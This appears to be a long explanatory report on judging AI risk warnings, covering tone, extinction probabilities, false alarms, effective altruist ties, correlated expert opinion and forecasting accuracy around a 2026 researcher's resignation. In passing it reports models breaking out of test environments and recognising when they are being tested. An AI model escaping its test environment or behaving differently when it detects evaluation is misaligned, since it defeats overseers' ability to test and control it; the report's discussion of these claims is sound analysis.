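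Critics of AI warnings often object to their tone. IridiumEagle mentioned both Leopold Aschenbrenner's youth and his breathless enthusiasm. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, called the Anthropic researchers' rhetoric "deranged". Newport's own style is also heated. He compares giving AI agents more power to mounting Gatling guns on horses and releasing them in Times Square, and his title accuses Anthropic of a threat that nobody there had made.

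Most of Newport's article is about the content, however. He argues that the danger comes from a narrow type of system, AI agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run unsupervised for days. He thinks companies could stop developing these agents with almost no loss of expected revenue, and he doubts the agents could become superintelligent on their own. A reader who dismissed Newport for his tone would miss a specific proposal that legislators could examine.

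Length can also act as a cue. A 165-page essay like Aschenbrenner's looks thorough even to someone who reads only the summary, much as a large number of arguments can impress people who don't consider any of them.

### Calling for action

Some researchers avoid recommending policies because they worry that people will stop seeing them as impartial. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues tested this with a fictional climate scientist called Dave Wilson. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, written by one of the researchers, explains that participants read his biography and one Facebook post. The posts ranged from describing new evidence to calling for a particular policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports a sample of 1,235 Americans.

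Wilson was about as credible when he called for action on climate change, or for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations, as when he just described the evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations. People may have objected to the policy and thought less of him for supporting it, just as an implausible claim lowers a listener's opinion of the speaker.

If AI researchers get similar treatment, Coxon probably lost little by asking for action in general. His suggestion of a temporary ban was riskier, at least with people who dislike the idea. But Wilson's post was easy to ignore and promoted an interview that participants never saw, whereas Coxon accused two named companies in front of a very large audience. Wilson was also an older white man, which fits a common stereotype of a scientist. The researchers suggest that scientists who don't fit it may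 have less freedom to campaign.

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Jones wrote "We all love a nice round number" about the estimates of 10%, 20% and 30% that followed Coxon's resignation. He thinks people are inventing the numbers, and that constant exaggeration distracts from dangers he considers real, such as AI that helps build biological weapons. Axios took the warnings far more seriously but described them as "impossible to validate or appraise".

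A round number is weak evidence that the speaker made it up. Someone who is unsure whether a risk is 5% or 20% would mislead people by calling it 11.3%. But a round number doesn't show that the speaker had any reasoning behind it either, so listeners should ask how the speaker arrived at it.

City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems help to build more capable successors. In an invented example, a forecaster might estimate a 50% chance that this happens within ten years, a 40% chance that developers would then lose control, and a 50% chance that everyone would die if they did. Multiplying these gives 10%. A critic who put the last figure at 5% would get 1%, and both would know that they disagreed about how likely loss of control is to kill everyone. A forecaster who cannot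 break an estimate into steps like these, or say what would change it, may only be putting a number on a feeling.

Defenders of these estimates can reply that words are worse than numbers. People differ widely in what they understand by "likely", and a "serious risk" could mean 1% to one legislator and 40% to another. In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues analysed nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and found that replacing the numbers with broad categories, like the verbal ones intelligence analysts use, made the forecasts less accurate. The numbers therefore contained information that the categories lost. But those forecasts could be checked within a few years at most, and estimates of extinction may not contain as much information.

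Speakers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and others also read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

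People's trust in the figure averaged 4.52 when they saw it alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The small drop with the range was not statistically significant, though the four online experiments combined did show a slight loss. Trust in the people who wrote the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 in the same three conditions, so the range had almost no effect on it. The result was similar for immigration, where people's existing attitudes affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

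Readers on the BBC website saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, either alone or with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but did not reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later found much the same when they tested Covid-19 statistics on 10,519 people.

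AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about extinction, concluded in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 research that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a fair reading for official statistics, but the ranges in that research described figures that statisticians had measured, while "more than 10%" is a judgment about the future with a lower limit and no upper one. The experiments give speakers some reason to quantify their doubts, but they don't show that listeners will, or should, trust a number that isn't based on measurements.

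### Calm language

Coxon said that senior staff soften their phrasing for the press. According to Axios, his former colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If both are right, the people who sound calmest in public may be among the most worried.

Dario Amodei is a possible example. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that some of the least sensible voices came to dominate the debate in 2023 and 2024, with "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He also objected to the thinking behind it, including the belief that disaster is inevitable. But in September 2025 he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. That is higher than the lower limit Hubinger gave for extinction, although Amodei's phrase could cover disasters other than extinction.

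Legal language can make almost any danger sound routine. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock version of the extinction warning that lawyers might write for investors before Anthropic's share sale. The warning offers no guarantee that the company's products "will not precipitate the collapse of civilization". Someone skimming a long list of risks could easily miss that sentence, though it describes much the same danger as Coxon's posts.

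AI tools may make tone even less informative. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had a Google model rewrite texts in chains of 100 steps, telling it each time to share the important parts. Texts that began with different levels of certainty and emotion ended up moderately confident and emotionally flat. Human readers found the rewritten texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

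In one test, an average of fewer than nine of a news article's 26 details remained after 100 rewrites. Names and places lasted longer than evidence and qualifications. Few real articles are rewritten that many times, but most of the loss happened within the first 20 rewrites. A legislator who reads an AI summary of a warning may therefore learn little about how the warning's author sounded, and might also miss the author's doubts.

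### Warnings that seem not to come true

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Someone who remembers those warnings and sees that humanity is still here may be less inclined to believe the next one. Natural hazards researchers call this the false-alarm or cry-wolf effect.

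The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%, after the researchers accounted for other differences. When a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, most residents did not take shelter at the first siren. Investigators thought frequent sirens in the past were part of the reason.

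Other research has found that false alarms have weaker effects. In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina and then came ashore further north. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the false alarm over Bertha had little influence on whether residents left before Fran. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. More false alarms reduced trust in the advice, but slightly reducing them made no significant difference. When the advice included the probability of freezing, people made better decisions and were more likely to follow it.

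This supports giving probabilities in AI warnings too, but the comparison with weather is loose. A weather service issues many warnings about the same kind of event, and residents soon learn what happened, while AI warnings come from many people and often have no date. Coxon's posts attracted far more attention than the earlier warnings, which suggests that false alarms had not badly damaged interest in the subject, though people can pay attention to a warning without believing it.

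Jones, who accuses the industry of crying wolf, lists several predictions that he says have not come true. Some clearly failed, such as Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years. But that was a promise about a different technology, and its failure is weak evidence of how reliable people who warn about AI are. The list also includes a May 2023 statement that called extinction a risk but gave no date, so it cannot have failed yet. Jones also includes fears of losing control of AI, although OpenAI and Anthropic had reported three months earlier that their models had broken out of test environments.

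When a forecaster gives an event a low probability, its absence is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills thousands of people within ten years, another gives 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If ten years pass without a disaster, the listener should lower the chance that the first forecaster was right from 50% to only 48%. If the first forecaster had said 90%, the listener should lower that chance to 9%. A forecaster who repeatedly gives 10% warnings will also lose credibility if none of the disasters happen. If the two forecasters gave 10% and 1% chances for each of ten unrelated disasters and none happened, the chance that the first was right should fall to about 28%.

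Extinction is a special case because only survivors can look back at the warnings, and they will find that it did not happen, whether the risk was 1% or 50%.

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it and prevented the harm. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired huge numbers of computers that might have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, and later models did make machine-written spam and fake articles common, though critics still often mock the decision. A legislator who hears that an earlier warning was a false alarm should ask what it predicted, by when and with what probability, and whether anyone acted on it.

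### Whether tone predicts accuracy

In the research that Sah and colleagues reviewed, confident people were often more accurate, but the link was sometimes weak, and some studies found none. Philip Tetlock found that more confident political experts tended to make worse forecasts. Nobody appears to have compared the tone of AI forecasts with their accuracy. If alarmed forecasters turned out to be right as often as calm ones, tone would be no evidence of accuracy and listeners should ignore it.

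Confidence is more informative in some kinds of testimony. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when police run a line-up properly, eyewitnesses who are highly confident in their first identification are surprisingly accurate, while those with low confidence often make mistakes. These witnesses report something they saw, before anyone has told them whether they were right. Coxon's certainty that models recognise tests is a little like theirs, because he described it as a daily experience, but he has never seen a superintelligence and so has no such experience behind his certainty about what one will do.

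A change in a speaker's tone may be more informative than the tone itself. Alarm carries little weight from someone who is alarmed by every new model, and more from a researcher who was calm about earlier ones. Axios reported that dozens of people inside the AI companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months. They may have seen new evidence or caught the mood from one another, so a listener should ask what each of them had seen before they started to worry.

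## Affiliation and group membership

Many critics of the September 2026 warnings say that Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who backed him come from one movement, effective altruism, and that listeners should therefore discount what they say. These critics think the insiders learned their fear from each other. The fear of dozens of insiders is strong evidence of danger if each came to it independently, but much weaker evidence if they all learned it from the same few people.

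### What the effective altruist label tells a listener

Effective altruism took shape about 15 years ago and grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the movement's public face, was later convicted of fraud. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement came under attack again after the AI warnings. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and a White House memo accused it of putting "shrimp over families", apparently a jab at its interest in animal welfare. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation.

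Effective altruism also has critics on the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists instead of distant strangers. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP, the news agency behind eNCA's article, that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. Both could be right, since money could be shifting toward effective altruists even if global health has received more than AI in total.

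Effective altruism has no leader or membership test, so it is hard to say who belongs. Dario Amodei was a key figure in its early days but now distances himself from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, one of its leading advocates. Even the movement's main funder is difficult to classify. In a note added to *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes* in March 2025, Gooen (2020) gave his impression that Open Philanthropy funded most effective altruist activity but did not claim to be highly effective altruist itself. This uncertainty lets critics apply the label to almost anyone who works on AI safety and lets almost anyone reject it.

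The label "effective altruist" suggests which premises a speaker is likely to accept. Many effective altruists who work on AI believe that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. They also believe that almost any goal, pursued hard enough, gives a system reasons to gather resources and remove obstacles. A listener who knows this can look for these two premises in a warning and ask what supports them. Some effective altruists also give great weight to the trillions of people who might live in the far future, but a listener doesn't have to share that view to object to the deaths of eight billion people now.

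The label "effective altruist" doesn't reliably indicate what a speaker wants done. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked for the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body close to the effective altruism movement, and later argued that the US should reach superintelligence before its rivals, while Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improvements in model capabilities.

### Coxon's reported ties

A week after Coxon resigned, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that the public had misunderstood Coxon's story. Goertzel described him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the industry with his mind made up and then timed his departure with help from a well-organised network, whereas most people had heard about a programmer who became alarmed by his own work.

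Goertzel's main evidence is a $20,159 scholarship that he says Coxon received in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their money also funds Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Goertzel credits the figure to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, but calls the exact amount "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

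Other accusations concern publicity. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, claimed Coxon's posts were the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation". On 24 September, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) named the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent people in AI safety. The table separates claims that readers can check from those they have to take on trust.

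| Claim about Coxon | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| He was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" | Goertzel | Stated as fact, and easy for the college to confirm |
| Newspeak House took money from two effective altruist funds | Goertzel, who writes "reportedly" | Second-hand |
| He received $20,159 from Good Ventures | The Capital Research Center, as cited by Goertzel | Alleged; the programme existed, but the payment is hard to confirm |
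| He hopes to do work like that of Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project | His own interview with Time | On the record |
| Accounts that warn of AI extinction spread his posts within minutes | Thayer, as reported by Ough | Checkable on X, but coordination is an inference |
| DEY. booked his interviews | Unnamed sources of Pirate Wires | Alleged, and at odds with his own account |
| DEY. booked the campaigner Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with the announcement | One unnamed source of Pirate Wires | Alleged |

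Coxon had denied the central charge before Pirate Wires made it. He wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and according to Pirate Wires he insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. Goertzel partly accepts the first denial, since Coxon's fear of AI "seems heartfelt" to him.

### What the ties would change

If the scholarship is real, it is weak evidence of a financial motive, because $20,000 four years earlier is small compared with an AI researcher's pay. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a recipient trying to please him would probably have acted differently. The scholarship is more useful as a clue to what Coxon believed before he saw the inside of an AI company.

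That affects how much listeners can learn from his alarm. If a researcher joins with no view about AI risk and leaves alarmed, something he saw there may have changed his mind. A researcher who arrives already convinced might have given the same warning whatever he saw, so his warning is weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Goertzel's point is therefore a good one if listeners had thought Coxon changed his mind there. It matters much less for his report that models detect when someone is testing them, because other employees can confirm that whatever he believed in 2022.

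The route Goertzel describes is also common. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, has for years encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at the leading companies. Goertzel calls this part of a "playbook", though he adds that it "isn't a stupid idea". People who fear a technology have an obvious reason to work on making it safer, just as people who worry about crime have a reason to join the police.

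The publicity claims bear on Coxon's honesty. If DEY. was booking his interviews when he said he was working with nobody, he misled people, and they should give less weight to his account of what executives say in private. But the firm might have offered help after his denial, or he might not have thought of a few bookings as working together. Even without an unnamed source, it is clear that he planned the announcement, because the Wall Street Journal had its interview ready 18 minutes before his first post.

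Thayer's evidence of coordination is weaker. People who write about AI extinction would share a post like Coxon's within minutes whether they had known about it for weeks or had just seen it. To tell these apart, Thayer would need to show that the same accounts reacted faster than they had to earlier resignations, or that they posted material they could only have prepared in advance. He also found it suspicious that the resignation came so close to the release of a radical AI bill, but AI legislation is proposed so often that a resignation in almost any month would have fallen near some proposal.

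In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, Wang (2026) makes the broader allegation that effective altruists used political action committees, charities and research groups in a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Kessler (2026), in the Wall Street Journal column *‘Effective Altruism’ Is Another Term for Media Bias*, accuses the movement of placing journalists in newsrooms. Organised campaigns are normal in politics, including among trade associations and environmental groups. A campaign gives listeners a reason to doubt that the people making a claim are speaking independently, but it does not show that the claim is false.

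### The same charge against the critics

Many of the people who make these accusations have ties to the AI industry themselves. Goertzel heads SingularityNET, which is trying to build artificial general intelligence and would suffer from a ban. Elon Musk, who called the affair a "psy op", owns a leading AI company. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, has been an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Sacks is also an investor, and the New York Times reported in November 2025 that he had kept stakes in more than 400 companies with links to AI. He denied using his post to benefit himself.

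This side also has organised funding. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a group of political action committees with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI laws. Anyone who rejects Coxon's warning because of one scholarship would have to reject much of the reassurance for the same reason.

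Ties also predict opinions less reliably than either side assumes. Goertzel was once director of research at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares works there, and Goertzel describes it as part of the movement's "harder-line wing". Musk himself has warned of catastrophe from AI. Whether the Good Ventures payment happened doesn't depend on Goertzel's interests, so the right response to his claim is to look for a record of it.

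### "Doomer", "hoax" and the parties

Ough defines doomers as people who argue that there is a high risk of AI causing human extinction, but in practice people use the word far more broadly. Goertzel applies it to Coxon, and The Information uses the similar word "doomsayer" in its headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Evan Hubinger, who gives extinction a chance of more than 10% and still works at Anthropic, could get the same label as a protester who thinks extinction is nearly certain and wants all AI research to stop. A listener who hears only "doomer" therefore can't tell how likely the speaker thinks extinction is or what the speaker wants done about it.

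President Trump's word, "hoax", is a more serious accusation than "doomer", because it implies that somebody knows the claim is false, whereas a doomer may be sincere and mistaken. Evidence of sincerity, such as the shares that Coxon gave up, therefore counts against the accusation of a hoax but does not rebut that of being a doomer. Republican voters can also infer from the president's word which side their leader is on.

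People had already begun to associate positions on AI risk with political parties. According to Ough, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action after Coxon's posts. Senator Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, proposed banning superintelligence. Thayer read the episode as an attempt to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, thought the main result was "everyone scurrying back to their corners, just with more gusto".

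Shultz is an exception because his view fits neither side. He does not trust Anthropic at all, so he wanted Coxon to give harder evidence of what he had seen there. He complained that Coxon's interviews never made clear how much he knew about the company's inner workings, and that Coxon was wrong to say that nothing ever leaks from Anthropic. A reader of any party could check these objections, because they concern what Coxon said or left out.

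### One scientist with two opinions

Group loyalty can also determine whom people regard as an expert. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) tested this with about 1,500 American adults. Participants were shown fictional scientists who had a doctorate from one leading university, a professorship at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. They then read an extract from a book by the scientist. Some participants read that a risk was serious, and others that it was slight or unproven. The extracts were about climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns.

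The researchers had also measured participants' values. Hierarchical individualists accept differences of rank and dislike interference with markets and personal choice. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and more collective responsibility. When the climate scientist said that global warming was real and dangerous, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of hierarchical individualists. When the same man, with the same career, said that the evidence was unsettled, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to call him an expert.

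If each side of a dispute counts as experts only those who agree with it, each will find that most experts are on its side, and both can sincerely say that they follow the experts. Kahan and colleagues found that the two groups they studied did disagree about what most scientists believe. In AI, someone who already expects disaster can point to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and someone who doesn't can point to Yann LeCun, and neither has to deny that credentials matter.

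The experiment does not prove that participants reasoned badly, though. A surprising claim is also evidence about the person who makes it, so people who start with different beliefs about global warming can reasonably form different opinions of the same scientist, even if they have no group to defend.

*Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) raises this problem about many experiments of this kind. People's values and their earlier beliefs go together, so an experiment that varies neither cannot show which one affects their judgments. For a listener, it matters where the earlier belief came from. If it came from studying the climate, using it to judge a scientist is reasonable. If it came from friends who would have said the same thing whatever the climate was doing, the listener is using the group's opinion to dismiss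 evidence against that opinion.

### Whether a party cue blocks an argument

A more pessimistic theory is that people stop responding to arguments once they know which side their party has taken. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave students a proposal for either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. Liberal students backed even the harsh version when told that Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed even the generous one when told that Republicans did.

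Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested the theory on a much larger scale in *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues*. They recruited 4,531 American partisans and used 48 persuasive messages containing arguments and evidence, covering 24 current policy issues. They varied whether participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position.

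The leaders' positions changed people's attitudes, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. Participants seemed to treat the leader's view and the message as separate pieces of information and add them together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president's opposition lowers support for an AI safety law by 10 points and a good argument raises it by 5. A voter who encounters both would become 5 points less supportive. An observer might conclude that the argument had failed, although the drop would have been 10 points without it.

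This is fairly good news for anyone who has to explain AI risk to a hostile audience, but the researchers gave people the messages to read. Outside an experiment, a Republican who hears that the warnings are a hoax, or a Democrat who hears that the reassurance comes from Trump's investors, may never open the article. The messages also concerned policies, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a forecast of extinction, which readers have much less information to judge.

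### How many voices there are

Using affiliation to estimate how many separate opinions a group contains is sounder than using it to guess at motives. If all 100 signatories of an open letter took their view from one teacher, the letter is closer to one expert's opinion than to 100 separate ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the mathematics in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. Suppose that n people each estimate some quantity, that they are equally accurate, and that the correlation between the errors of any two of them is r. When r is 0, one person's mistake reveals nothing about another's. When r is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of a single estimate, a measure of how far it tends to fall from the truth, is σ². The variance of the group's average is then:

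(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With independent people, r is 0 and the variance is just σ² ÷ n, so every extra person helps. The group as a whole is therefore worth this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 100 signatories, this is about 2 if r = 0.5 (100 ÷ 50.5) and about 9 if r = 0.1 (100 ÷ 10.9).

A group whose members' errors have an average correlation of r is never worth more than 1 ÷ r independent people, however large it becomes. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of leading AI companies, had 1,171 signatures. If r is 0.1, the signatories are worth 9.9 independent people. The last thousand or so signatures added less than one independent person to that total, while a single outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would have added one.

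Whether the signatories count as 2 independent voices or 9 makes a large difference. Suppose one signatory's opinion, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2. In the simplest version of the model, where the errors follow a bell curve and everyone gives the same opinion, two independent voices have a combined ratio of 4 and raise a 10% estimate of danger to 31%. Nine have a ratio of 512 and raise it to 98%. Two readers can therefore agree about how good each signatory is and still reach very different conclusions because they disagree about how independent the signatories are.

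Nobody has measured r for people who warn about AI. The formula uses a single r for the whole group, although two colleagues on the same team probably share more errors than two people at rival companies. It also leaves out employees who read the statement and did not sign. Still, it shows that a long list of names from one community should impress a legislator much less than its length suggests.

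### Where the correlation comes from

People who learned machine learning from the same few teachers will tend to share those teachers' blind spots. Many people in AI safety also know the subject through the same small set of books and essays, including those of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so a flawed argument in one of them could mislead hundreds of readers at once.

Funding can tie together organisations that look separate. Redwood Research, a non-profit, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach from outside the company. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. A legislator who hears from Redwood, a researcher with a Good Ventures scholarship and an Anthropic employee may see them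 as a watchdog, a whistleblower and an insider. If the report about Coxon's scholarship is right, Moskovitz's money has reached all three people or their institutions. This is not evidence that any of them is wrong about AI, but together they are probably weaker evidence than three independent witnesses would be.

People who think AI might end humanity are more likely to choose a career in AI safety than people who dismiss the idea. A survey of AI safety researchers will therefore find a lot of worry even if the researchers haven't influenced each other, just as a survey of priests will find a lot of belief in God. The view of Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, is slightly more informative, because he was sceptical when AI became one of effective altruism's main causes and changed his mind later. But AFP met him at an effective altruist conference, which people who had stayed sceptical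 were less likely to attend.

This applies equally to sceptics. Computer scientists who lived through earlier periods of exaggerated promises may share a habit of expecting disappointment. Investors who dine together hear the same reassurances, and columnists borrow from one another. The report of Coxon's scholarship comes from the Capital Research Center. Thayer, whose account of a public relations operation Musk shared with his followers, is also from the Center. A reader who saw the story in ten places might think ten people had looked into it, but with ten reports and r = 0.8, the formula gives the equivalent of about 1.2 independent reports.

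A group with few independent opinions may still be right, because its members may agree after seeing the same good evidence. If 100 doctors recommend a drug after reading one large trial, their errors are highly correlated, since a flaw in the trial would mislead them all. But if the trial is excellent, it is enough evidence on its own. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI may agree with each other because they socialize together, or because they have all watched models break out of test environments.

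When members of a group agree about an AI risk, a legislator can find out whether they are relying on the same evidence or on each other by asking each of them separately what changed their mind. If they name the same experiment, the legislator can ask to see it and have someone outside the group check it. If they name each other or the same essay, the legislator should treat their agreement as roughly one person's opinion, and read the essay if there is one.

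## Who has forecast AI accurately

Listeners who guess how reliable a forecaster is from age, employer, tone or friends can sometimes check the forecaster's past predictions instead. Several groups and individuals made dated predictions about AI between 2021 and 2025, and many of these can now be compared with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and critics had dismissed some of the most accurate ones as young, alarmed or out to make money.

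### How to score a forecast

A forecaster can be well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, and still not be useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

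(stated probability − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

For example, in 2022 a group of skilled forecasters and a group of experts estimated when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI did so in July 2025. The skilled forecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, so their scores on this question were:

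- skilled forecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The two groups' scores look similar because both groups were badly wrong, but the experts had considered the event about 3.7 times as likely as the other group had. Using that likelihood ratio, a listener who had thought either group equally likely to be the better guide should now give the experts a 79% chance, based on this question alone.

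The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability q but says p, the score they should expect is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on what they say, and it is zero when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 95% to sound impressive should expect a score 0.06 worse. This penalty can't apply to a forecaster who says only that something "could" happen.

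### Fame and confidence

According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He wondered what the word "expert" meant if they could differ so much, and spent about two decades collecting the forecasts behind *Expert Political Judgment*.

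The experts typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, they would have done better by giving each outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, were also more accurate than the experts. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen.

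Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. He thought this was because the media like people who interpret everything through one big idea and sound certain, and such people are overconfident. Experts with one big idea did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field.

A listener who chose among Tetlock's experts by fame or confidence would have chosen badly. Tetlock's results may not apply equally to all forecasts about AI, though. They seem most relevant to the parts of a forecast that concern governments, because a coup or an election can depend on a few people's decisions, while computing power and test scores have followed fairly steady trends.

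### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared two kinds of forecaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on various dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

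By September 2025, the answers to 38 of these questions were known. The institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
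| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The experts were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps they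 expected more from new technology in general, which happened to help them on AI and hurt them on hydrogen.

Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to combine forecasts instead of relying on one person's. However, combining forecasts cannot remove an error that nearly everyone makes, as happened with AI.

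### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

In 2025, the institute set up a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. They answer new questions roughly every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's February 2026 survey asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of the survey left out the nuance in the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but readers can check its complaint by comparing the summary with the full report.

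Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
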